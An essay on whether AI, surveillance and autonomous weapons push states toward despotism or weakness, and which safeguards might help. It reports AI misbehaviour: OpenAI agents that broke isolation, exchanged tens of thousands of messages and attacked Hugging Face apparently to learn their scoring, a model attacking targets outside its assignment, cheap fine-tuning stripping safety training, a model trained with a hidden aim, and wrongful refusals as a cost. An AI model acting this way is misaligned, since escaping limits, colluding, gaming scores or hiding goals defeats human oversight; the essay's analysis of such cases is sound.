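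More capable AI systems have failed in less mechanical ways. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber-security test. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, in simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs. The researchers had switched off its cyber-security safeguards.

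These models were not controlling weapons, and the simple image-recognition software in a drone does not make plans of this kind. But a ruler who wanted to replace generals as well as riflemen would need systems that do. He would also have to trust those systems without loyal officers to check what they were doing, and if he used them to seize power, he might be unable to control them.

An autonomous weapon that disobeys orders is a poor substitute for a soldier with a conscience. A conscript who refuses to shoot his neighbours restrains the ruler when restraint matters most, but a machine that exceeds its orders could just as easily fire on a crowd the ruler had told it to leave alone. That risk may deter a cautious ruler from automating his army, though a desperate one might accept it.

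This objection should also weaken if the technology improves, because companies and armies want AI systems that reliably follow orders. A system that reliably obeyed its legitimate commander would obey his order to ignore an election, unless its makers had taught it to refuse.

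## Could the same technologies leave the state too weak instead?

Surveillance software and autonomous weapons are most dangerous to a free society if governments hold most of them. But a small drone costs a few hundred dollars, and anyone can download a capable AI model. If these tools help rebels, criminals and private companies more than they help governments, the state may lose the ability to enforce its own laws. The power imbalance would then shrink or even reverse, but citizens would not necessarily be freer.

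### Why liberty needs a capable state

A free society needs courts and police to stop a gang from burning down a newspaper or a landlord from beating tenants for how they vote, and the government must be able to collect taxes to pay for them. Lebanon had elections and a lively press, but its citizens could not make the state protect them. In August 2020, about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate that officials had left in Beirut's port for years exploded and killed more than 200 people. Politicians then obstructed the judge investigating the explosion, while the armed movement Hezbollah kept a force that the Lebanese army could not control.

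In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a narrow space between a despotic state and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to do its job. A Cato Institute book review gives Lebanon as a modern example of an absent Leviathan. Stabroek News' *Democracy on a knife-edge* (2019) illustrates the argument with a conversation in which one man complains that his government is the biggest thief of all, and a shopkeeper thanks God that his people "just steal from each other".

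People can lack freedom even where there is little theft or violence. In *State-in-Society 2.0*, a review of recent books on the state, Wang explains that where the state is weak, tribes and kinship groups may regulate people's lives through what Acemoglu and Robinson call a "cage of norms". For example, a clan may decide whom a woman marries, and the absence of police in her village does not make her any freer.

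### A race between state and society

Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, turned the book's central idea into a model. An elite controls the state, whose capacity is s. Society has its own capacity, x, which is people's ability to organise and act together. Both run from 0 to 1 and wear away unless someone keeps investing in them. The two sides compete for the country's income, and the elite wins if its lead, s − x, is greater than a random number that stands for luck. So

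chance that the elite wins = H(s − x),

where H rises from 0 to 1 as the elite's lead grows. It rises fastest when the two sides are level, because a little extra strength is then most likely to decide the result. The table shows this for the distribution of luck that Acemoglu and Robinson use in their own simulation.

| Elite's lead (s − x) | Elite's chance of winning | What the elite gains from another 0.1 of capacity | What society gains from another 0.1 |
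|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9.9 points | 9.9 points |
| 0.3 | 78% | 7.3 points | 8.5 points |
| 0.7 | 98% | 1.5 points | 2.7 points |

Suppose each side adds 0.1 of capacity only if doing so raises its chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points. Both sides then invest when they are level and when the elite leads by 0.3. Each has to keep up with the other, so both grow until they reach full strength. Acemoglu and Robinson call the result an inclusive state, one that can do a great deal but must answer to an organised society.

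When the elite leads by 0.7, neither side finds investment worthwhile. As society's capacity declines, rebuilding it becomes harder because people have to found new organisations instead of enlarging old ones, and eventually society gives up. The elite also lets its capacity decline, but only until its lead is small enough to make investment worthwhile again. The result is a despotic state. If society starts far ahead, the same reasoning leads to a weak state.

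The model therefore implies that despots end up with less capable states than governments that face strong societies. As evidence, Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that taxes in 1860 came to about 10 per cent of national income in Switzerland and 5 per cent in despotic Prussia. But the Swiss figure is little better than a guess, because they had no records of what the cantons collected. Swiss central taxes came to only about 1.8 per cent, and the two adjusted this figure upward partly on the basis of how cantonal and federal taxes compared in 1965 and 2018.

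The same shock can have opposite effects in different countries, and this result is more useful for judging new technology. On their account, war with the Habsburgs pushed the loosely organised Swiss cantons into building a common state that still answered to local assemblies. The Thirty Years War helped the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia override his assemblies and tax without their consent. Montenegro's clans fought the Ottomans almost continuously but still refused to be governed. When Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, they revolted, and a clansman killed him in 1860. By the same logic, software that makes tax collection easier might help a weak state become inclusive but help a stronger one become despotic.

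The despotic and weak outcomes also depend on impatience. Acemoglu and Robinson prove that if both the state and society care enough about the distant future, every country ends up with a strong state and a strong society, wherever it starts. But in their model, society can always rebuild its strength if it is willing to make the effort. Surveillance that finds organisers early could make that effort too great even for patient people.

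### Doubts about the corridor

Reviewers have admired the ambition of *The Narrow Corridor* more than its precision. Surdea-Hernea (2021), in *Book review*, notes that the book's meaning of "liberty" changes with the society it discusses, which lets it compare classical Greece with Saudi Arabia. This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute. Liberal Currents' *A Fraught and Narrow Corridor for Liberty* observes that the evidence consists of narrative histories, and Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, wants the theory to address counterexamples.

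Dixit also thinks that "state" and "society" both need to be broken down into their parts. Wang similarly argues that state and society often overlap, because officials belong to families, tribes and regions. This matters for AI because the model counts technology companies, drug cartels and trade unions all as part of society. A country where a cartel has grown as strong as the state is not moving toward liberty.

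Wang also objects that the theory puts too much weight on how countries began, and so struggles to explain why states with similar origins later diverged. McCloskey, in *The statist neo-institutionalism of Acemoglu and Robinson*, complains that Acemoglu and Robinson are too fond of a big state, neglect the influence of ideas and confuse necessary conditions with sufficient ones. Even if every free country has a balance between state and society, that balance might not be enough to make a country free.

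Wang reports that the political scientist David Stasavage found that early forms of democracy thrived where states were weak. Medieval European rulers did not know what their subjects produced, so they had to negotiate with assemblies to get taxes, whereas China's rulers had a bureaucracy that could find out. This suggests that rulers' ignorance once gave their subjects bargaining power, and AI could take much of that power away. But Stasavage's finding doesn't show that a modern free society can do without a capable state, since medieval assemblies did not have to run national elections.

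### How AI could push in either direction

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at essentially every kind of decision. They think AGI could push a society out of the corridor in either direction, by making the state too strong or too weak.

Bullock and colleagues think part of the despotic danger is that many laws are tolerable only because nobody enforces them fully, and cheap monitoring would end that. Drivers often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, and Tesla's driving software learned the habit from them. In 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall the software, so the cars had to obey the law more strictly than people do. The researchers worry about governments applying such "perfect enforcement" to everyone. They also expect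 decisions to move from many officials to central systems, which a few people could control.

AI could also weaken the state by helping citizens and companies hide what they are doing. They might build financial structures too complicated for an inspector to follow, invent false identities, or overwhelm officials with the activity of billions of AI agents. Governments could use AI to detect these tactics, but they may be slow to do so. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which software correctly identified bogus firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department then acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up.

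Bullock and colleagues do not estimate which outcome is more likely. They expect a weak state if AGI spreads faster among individuals and private groups than among governments. Hammond had already argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) that AI would probably spread this way, because private firms adopt it quickly while constitutions limit what liberal governments can do with it. Even if AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, the American government could not force a defendant to take the test, but an employer might secretly use it to analyse a recording of his staff. Hammond therefore expected liberal governments to grow weaker relative to the rest of society.

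He did not welcome this, although he had once been an anarchist. He argued that individual rights have historically depended on strong central governments that could raise taxes and run courts. Where the state is weak, people still want order, and in Afghanistan the Taliban supplied it. He also expected that governments would be tempted into a totalitarian response if they saw AI as a threat to their authority.

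Hammond's forecast seems too general. The slow tax department fits it, but Chinese police forces bought facial recognition within months of local unrest. Governments may adopt technology faster when it protects them than when it improves their services. If private firms gain most from AI, power may move to a handful of companies rather than to ordinary citizens.

### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

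The American security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin has looked for earlier cases in which technology armed the weaker side. In *Power to the People* (2020), she distinguishes closed technologies such as nuclear weapons, which governments and elites keep to themselves, from open ones that the public can buy and adapt. She argues that violent groups tend to adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, portable and easy to hide, and that they seldom need the newest inventions.

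Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction. Cronin traces a wave of bombings across 52 countries between then and 1934, and finds that attacks became more common as dynamite's price fell. Her other main case is the Kalashnikov rifle, which the Soviet Union developed after the Second World War, kept secret at first, and later supplied to allies and rebel movements around the world. Cronin links the rifle's spread to insurgents winning more often after 1945.

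The rifle is weaker evidence than it looks, because insurgents often got it from a superpower that also gave them money and training, and many were fighting colonial governments that had less and less reason to stay. Luigi Lonardo, who reviewed the book in 2021, thought Cronin had not fully explained how easier access to a technology leads to more violence. The political scientist Deborah Avant objected that Cronin treats states as the source of order and overlooks how technology also helps states do harm.

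The history of dynamite shows more clearly that people who can hurt a government can't necessarily improve it. Russian revolutionaries who made their own dynamite blew up part of the Winter Palace in 1880 and killed Tsar Alexander II with hand-thrown bombs in 1881. On the morning of his death, he had approved a plan to consult elected representatives about new laws. His son abandoned the plan and introduced emergency powers that lasted until 1917.

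### Drones in Myanmar

Opponents of Myanmar's 2021 coup started with hunting rifles and soon added homemade guns. Some used 3D printers to make parts for a semi-automatic weapon whose designer had published the plans online. These weapons were good enough for ambushes, and fighters replaced them with captured or purchased rifles when they could. They also attached small bombs to commercial drones, including models built to spray crops.

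In October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies attacked Myanmar's army across northern Shan State, using drones to bomb outposts before their infantry moved in. More than 2,000 government soldiers surrendered in the town of Laukkai the following January. In August 2024 the alliance's forces took Lashio, the seat of one of the army's regional commands. The army still had all the jets, but cheap drones had allowed its enemies to attack from the air too.

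The army then adapted. It began conscripting young men in 2024 and bought large numbers of drones, along with equipment to jam its opponents' signals. It also dropped bombs from motorised paragliders, which are cheaper than helicopters. China pressured the rebels by closing border crossings and restricting supplies. One of the ethnic armies handed Lashio back in April 2025, and the army recaptured several other towns that year.

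This is good evidence that cheap technology can make repression harder, and that the advantage may not last. It is weaker evidence about what ordinary citizens could do alone, because some of the ethnic armies had been fighting for decades and had territory, income and trained commanders. Their victories also didn't automatically bring liberty. In April 2024 the group that held Laukkai put some of its own members on public trial there and executed three of them.

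### What an open AI model gives citizens

AI companies keep their most capable models on their own computers and can refuse or report users. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable equipment can run and change a copy. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier it had estimated a lag of about a year, though it measured the gap differently.

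If open models lagged the best closed ones by only a few months, any government would find it hard to keep AI to itself. An opposition party could use an open model to compare thousands of tally sheets after an election, or to translate a banned report into every local language. No company could cut off the party's access, as long as somebody kept publishing new models.

But a government with more chips can do more with the same model. If it has 100,000 AI chips and a network of dissidents has 100, it can run about a thousand copies of the model for every one the dissidents run. It can search everyone's messages while they search a few files. Publishing the model also takes nothing away from the government, which can run the open model too.

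Computing power in turn depends on things that governments can restrict. Large data centres need licences and a lot of electricity, and police can find them easily. A model may help someone design a drone, but it cannot supply the motors and batteries, most of which come from factories in China. Myanmar's rebels were ingenious, but they still suffered when China restricted their supplies.

Open models probably help small groups most with tasks where a single success is enough, such as breaking into a computer network. If 100 groups each have a 1 per cent chance of shutting down a power grid in a given year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. A government might be unable to prevent such attacks even if it had far more computers than all the groups combined.

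Cheap means of destruction would weaken the state without restoring a credible threat of rebellion. A lone saboteur with a private grievance may attack no matter what the ruler does, so the ruler gains nothing by respecting the vote. Such weapons protect free institutions only if enough of the people who have them can agree on when to use them.

### When is each danger greater?

Despotism is the more likely danger where the important technology needs large data centres or factories that a government can control, and where independent organisations are already weak. It also becomes more likely if the police adopt AI while courts and journalists fall behind. A weak state is more likely where armed groups can buy what they need as ordinary civilian goods, especially with a foreign supplier's help, and where the government is already short of money and competent officials. Rich countries mostly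 resemble the first description. They can afford to defend a power grid, and their governments can buy anything a rebel can, so despotism seems the greater risk for them.

A country can also face both dangers at once. Myanmar's army could bomb villages it could not govern. A state might likewise easily track peaceful activists, who use their own names and phones, but fail to track an armed gang that hides carefully. The activists, who are the people most likely to defend free institutions, would then be unable to resist the state or rely on it to protect them from others.

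People who live with a weak state may welcome a despotic one. In El Salvador, gangs killed 87 people over three days in March 2022. Legislators approved a state of emergency that suspended basic legal rights, and the authorities went on to arrest more than 80,000 people, many of them with little evidence. The murder rate fell to a small fraction of its earlier level. President Nayib Bukele won re-election in 2024 with about 85 per cent of the vote, although the constitution had long barred consecutive terms, and in 2025 his allies in the legislature abolished term limits. Many Salvadorans supported him because they had been more afraid of the gangs than of the government.

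## Which safeguards could keep the balance?

El Salvador's constitution contained a safeguard against presidents who wanted to stay in office. It failed because President Nayib Bukele's allies in the legislature had appointed the judges responsible for enforcing it. In 2021, a few months after their appointment, those judges ruled that he could run again. Proposed safeguards against a powerful state work in different ways, but each needs someone who can enforce it against a government that wants to break it.

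### Guns in private hands

The oldest proposal leaves enforcement to the citizens. In *Federalist 46* (1788), written to help persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution, James Madison considered what would happen if the federal government turned its army on the people. He reckoned that no country could keep more than a hundredth of its population under arms, which would give the United States at most 30,000 soldiers. Nearly half a million armed citizens would oppose them, so rebellion would not be hopeless.

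The United States remains within Madison's limit on the size of armies, with about 1.3 million people, less than half of one per cent of the population, on active duty. But militiamen in 1788 carried much the same muskets as soldiers, whereas civilians with hunting rifles today could not match an army with helicopters. Madison also expected the state governments to appoint the militia's officers and direct the resistance, which would have solved the coordination problem. Today governors command the National Guard in ordinary times, but the president can call it into federal service.

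It is hard to establish whether widespread gun ownership makes countries freer. David Kopel, Carlisle Moody and Howard Nemerov compared 59 countries in 2008 and found that those with the most guns per head tended to have more political and economic freedom and less corruption. However, people in rich countries can afford more guns, and free governments are more willing to let people own them, so this pattern could appear even if guns protected nobody's freedom. There are also large exceptions. Yemen has about 53 guns per 100 people, second only to the United States among sovereign countries, and has had decades of dictatorship and civil war. South Korea has about one gun for every 500 people, yet martial law there lasted only six hours in 2024.

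Joshua Horwitz, a campaigner for stricter gun laws, and Casey Anderson argue in *Guns, Democracy, and the Insurrectionist Idea* (2009) that private arms can endanger democracy. If individuals may decide when a government has become tyrannical, armed people can overrule unarmed voters. One of their examples is the American South after the Civil War, where white paramilitaries helped bring down elected governments that Black voters supported. In 1873, a white paramilitary force attacked a courthouse in Colfax, Louisiana, that Black supporters of the state government were defending. The attackers killed between 60 and 150 people, many of whom had already surrendered.

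Private guns make repression harder, but they also make it harder to enforce voting rights. Their advantage is that citizens can use them without waiting for a court to act. But citizens still have to coordinate with one another, and better weapons such as cheap drones would not solve that problem.

### Laws on cameras, soldiers and weapons

Legal limits are meant to stop the imbalance from widening. The European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places since February 2025, with exceptions for finding missing people, preventing an imminent attack and locating suspects in serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency police can start before getting approval. The Act sets looser rules for searches of recorded footage and does not cover national security.

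Hungary tested the ban almost immediately, in March 2025, when its parliament outlawed Pride marches and allowed police to identify marchers by facial recognition. Many lawyers thought this broke the AI Act, but the Act's penalties did not apply until August, and the European Commission had brought no case by the time of the march in June. By most estimates, more than 100,000 people marched anyway, and the police announced that they would not fine them. The size of the crowd seems to have protected the marchers more than the Act did.

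Many countries also restrict the use of soldiers against their own citizens. The American Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. Prosecutors, who answer to the president, have almost never brought a case, but courts have done more to restrict deployments. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let President Trump deploy the National Guard in Illinois against the governor's wishes while a lawsuit continued. About a week later he said he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, although the judges had no troops to make him comply. The Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to civilian agencies, however, so it would not stop a government from giving armed robots to its police or immigration officers.

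International rules on autonomous weapons are still at an early stage. In November 2026, members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the convention's decisions require consensus. The conference instead gave government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

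Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might do little to protect citizens from their own government. The convention covers armed conflicts and explicitly excludes riots and other internal disturbances, although negotiators could give a new protocol a wider scope. The chemical weapons treaty has a similar gap, since it bans tear gas in war but lets police use it at home. A ban on autonomous weapons could still help citizens indirectly by keeping governments from buying large numbers of them for their armies.

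### When a supplier refuses

A company could restrain a ruler by refusing to sell its technology for some purposes, as soldiers do by refusing orders. The best-documented test is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude model since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department had always forbidden lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

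In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree, or he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

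Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for national defence, but said current AI was too unreliable to run them. He objected to domestic surveillance because the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

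The department's spokesman replied that it was not interested in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. The department's complaint was about who decides. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and another official said the company had wanted the department to call it in real time whenever it needed an exception. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank close to Trump, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that if it supplies AI for critical missions and reserves control over lawful uses, commanders cannot be sure the AI will work when they need it.

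On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. Hegseth's department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations, and two courts have reached different results.

In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then it was undisputed that Anthropic could not reach or alter a model once the department was running it. In September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but said the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon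 Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The department can therefore still exclude Claude from its work. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings that favoured the executive.

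The refusal was a weak safeguard. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. Suppliers face much the same coordination problem as citizens, because one company's refusal achieves little unless its rivals also refuse. Even if the department had accepted the two restrictions, Anthropic could not have enforced them, since they existed only in a contract and the company could not see how the department used Claude.

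Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. But it also raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might not have been able to afford to refuse.

Hegseth's argument also has some force, because voters did not choose Anthropic's managers and cannot remove them. Judge Lin accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help it switch to another supplier. If the government can buy elsewhere, a company's refusal to sell is easy to reconcile with democracy but restrains the government very little.

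### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Companies can also build restrictions into the model itself, so that they still apply when the company cannot see what the customer is doing. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that companies design AI agents to refuse seriously illegal orders. They warn about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to whoever directs them and willing to break the law for that person. Since such agents would replace officials who can refuse illegal orders, they think the agents should refuse them too. Agents might even have one advantage over officials in this role, because a president's promise of a pardon would be no use to them.

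Anthropic has tried to build a safeguard into its constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 that describes the character and values it wants the AI model to have. The constitution notes that people seizing power have historically needed "many human hands" and says that Claude should refuse to be one of those hands, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the people involved to account, and whether those people are acting openly.

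These two approaches differ over who decides what is acceptable. If a system follows the law, lawyers can check its refusals against statutes and court rulings, but a ruler may change the law first. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, so a system that strictly followed the law might have enforced his decrees. A system that judged legitimacy could have refused, but its judgement would reflect how a private company had trained it.

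Whoever controls a model can retrain it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Companies have since added defences, but these do not constrain a government that has its own copy of a model. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its mainline models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* suggests that laws could require developers to let auditors inspect their training and to teach their systems to value liberal democracy. The essay also says that nobody knows how to write or enforce such laws, and that permanently committing to today's institutions would rule out better ones.

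Mistaken refusals would create pressure to weaken any such system. Suppose an army gives its AI a million lawful orders a year, and the AI wrongly refuses one in 10,000. Commanders would face 100 wrongful refusals a year and might never see a real coup attempt. They would reasonably demand an override, which a president could then use in a coup. The appeals court in Washington has already treated possible refusals as a reason to exclude a supplier. It relied partly on evidence that Claude had declined some requests from a government agency, although the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic later resolved the problem.

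A machine might also obstruct an elected government that was behaving lawfully. Software could confuse a president who is dismissing corrupt generals with one who is purging the army before a coup. One way to limit this danger is to have the machine refuse only plainly illegal orders. An Israeli court applied this standard to soldiers after border police killed nearly 50 Arab civilians at Kafr Qasim in 1956, saying that a "black flag" flies over such orders. Another way is to restrict the machine to openly declining to take part, as Anthropic asks of Claude in its constitution, without deceiving or sabotaging the people in charge. An elected government could then still give the job to people. A usurper could too, but he would have to find enough people willing to do it.

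### Several keys

A ruler cannot act alone if several people have to approve the use of a weapon. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret code among several people so that, for example, any three of five could reconstruct it, while any two would learn nothing about it. Engineers could build weapons that need such a code to operate.

Requiring more keys stops more unlawful orders but also blocks more lawful ones. In the invented example below, each keyholder has a 20 per cent chance of approving an unlawful order and a 10 per cent chance of blocking a lawful one, perhaps because nobody can reach him.

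| Who must approve | Chance that an unlawful order goes through | Chance that a lawful order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 20% | 10% |
| Any three of five | 6% | 1% |
| All five | 0.03% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five improves on a single keyholder in both respects. But the figures hold only if the keyholders decide independently, and five officials whom the president can dismiss may act as a single keyholder. American nuclear missile crews, for example, need at least two people for a launch, which protects against a rogue officer, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Control of the Thor missiles stationed in England from 1959 to 1963 was more divided, because a launch required a British and an American officer, and neither government could dismiss the other's officer. For weapons used at home, the keyholders could similarly come from the courts,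 the legislature and regional governments.

A state could also require a minimum share of humans in its security forces, so that a ruler would still need people who can refuse orders. A percentage may not be enough. Suppose a country has 95,000 human soldiers and police and 5,000 armed robots. Humans make up 95 per cent of the force, but the robots might be able to hold the capital alone while the humans stay in barracks. Limiting the number of armed machines that can operate inside the country would be more effective. But robots can spare police officers' lives, and an army may be reluctant to limit machines that its foreign rivals are buying.

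Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties in military AI, and there is some evidence that this can work. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its inner workings or training data, failed. Auditors therefore need deeper access than that, which a government can deny by classifying the system.

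### Safeguards that have to come early

All these proposals share a problem of circularity, because a safeguard meant to replace citizens' power to resist may depend on that same power. A rule binds a government only while someone can impose consequences for breaking it. A government that no longer needs its people can ignore a law on robots as easily as an election. It could dismiss the auditors, replace the keyholders and retrain the machines.

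A rule that protects citizens' power also depends on that power for its enforcement. Constitutions have always had this problem, so it is not as hopeless as it sounds. In Fearon's model, cancelling an election is a signal that everyone can see, and breaking a clear rule about machines could be another. "No armed robots on our streets" is easier for citizens to defend together than "proportionate use of autonomous systems", because anyone can recognise a violation. The signal only helps while people can still act on it, so the rule has to exist before the machines make resistance futile.

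Rules also last longer if breaking them takes time and many people. A president can ignore a statute at once, but he would need engineers and months of work to replace the locks on 10,000 weapons, and some of the engineers might reveal the plan. The most urgent safeguards are therefore limits on how many armed machines can operate at home, weapon locks whose keys are divided among several holders, and audits of military AI before armies rely on it. Rules about compensation or the proper use of recorded footage are less urgent because a working democracy can add them later.

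International competition makes it harder to act early. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build superintelligence would require speed and secrecy, which would shut the public out of decisions about who controls it. Katzke and Futerman think rival states could agree to hold back and verify that the others did too, because a system powerful enough to defeat foreign armies would also endanger the institutions of the state that built it. Their argument assumes that superintelligence could provide such a decisive military advantage. A smaller version of the problem already exists, since the major military powers that resisted binding rules in Geneva are considering each other's weapons as well as their citizens' rights.

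Limits on data should come early too, because a government can use old records for new purposes. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities recorded their residents' religion for ordinary administrative reasons. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used the registers to find Jews. In March 1943 members of the resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry, but they destroyed only about 15 per cent of the cards. By then the deportations had been under way for eight months.
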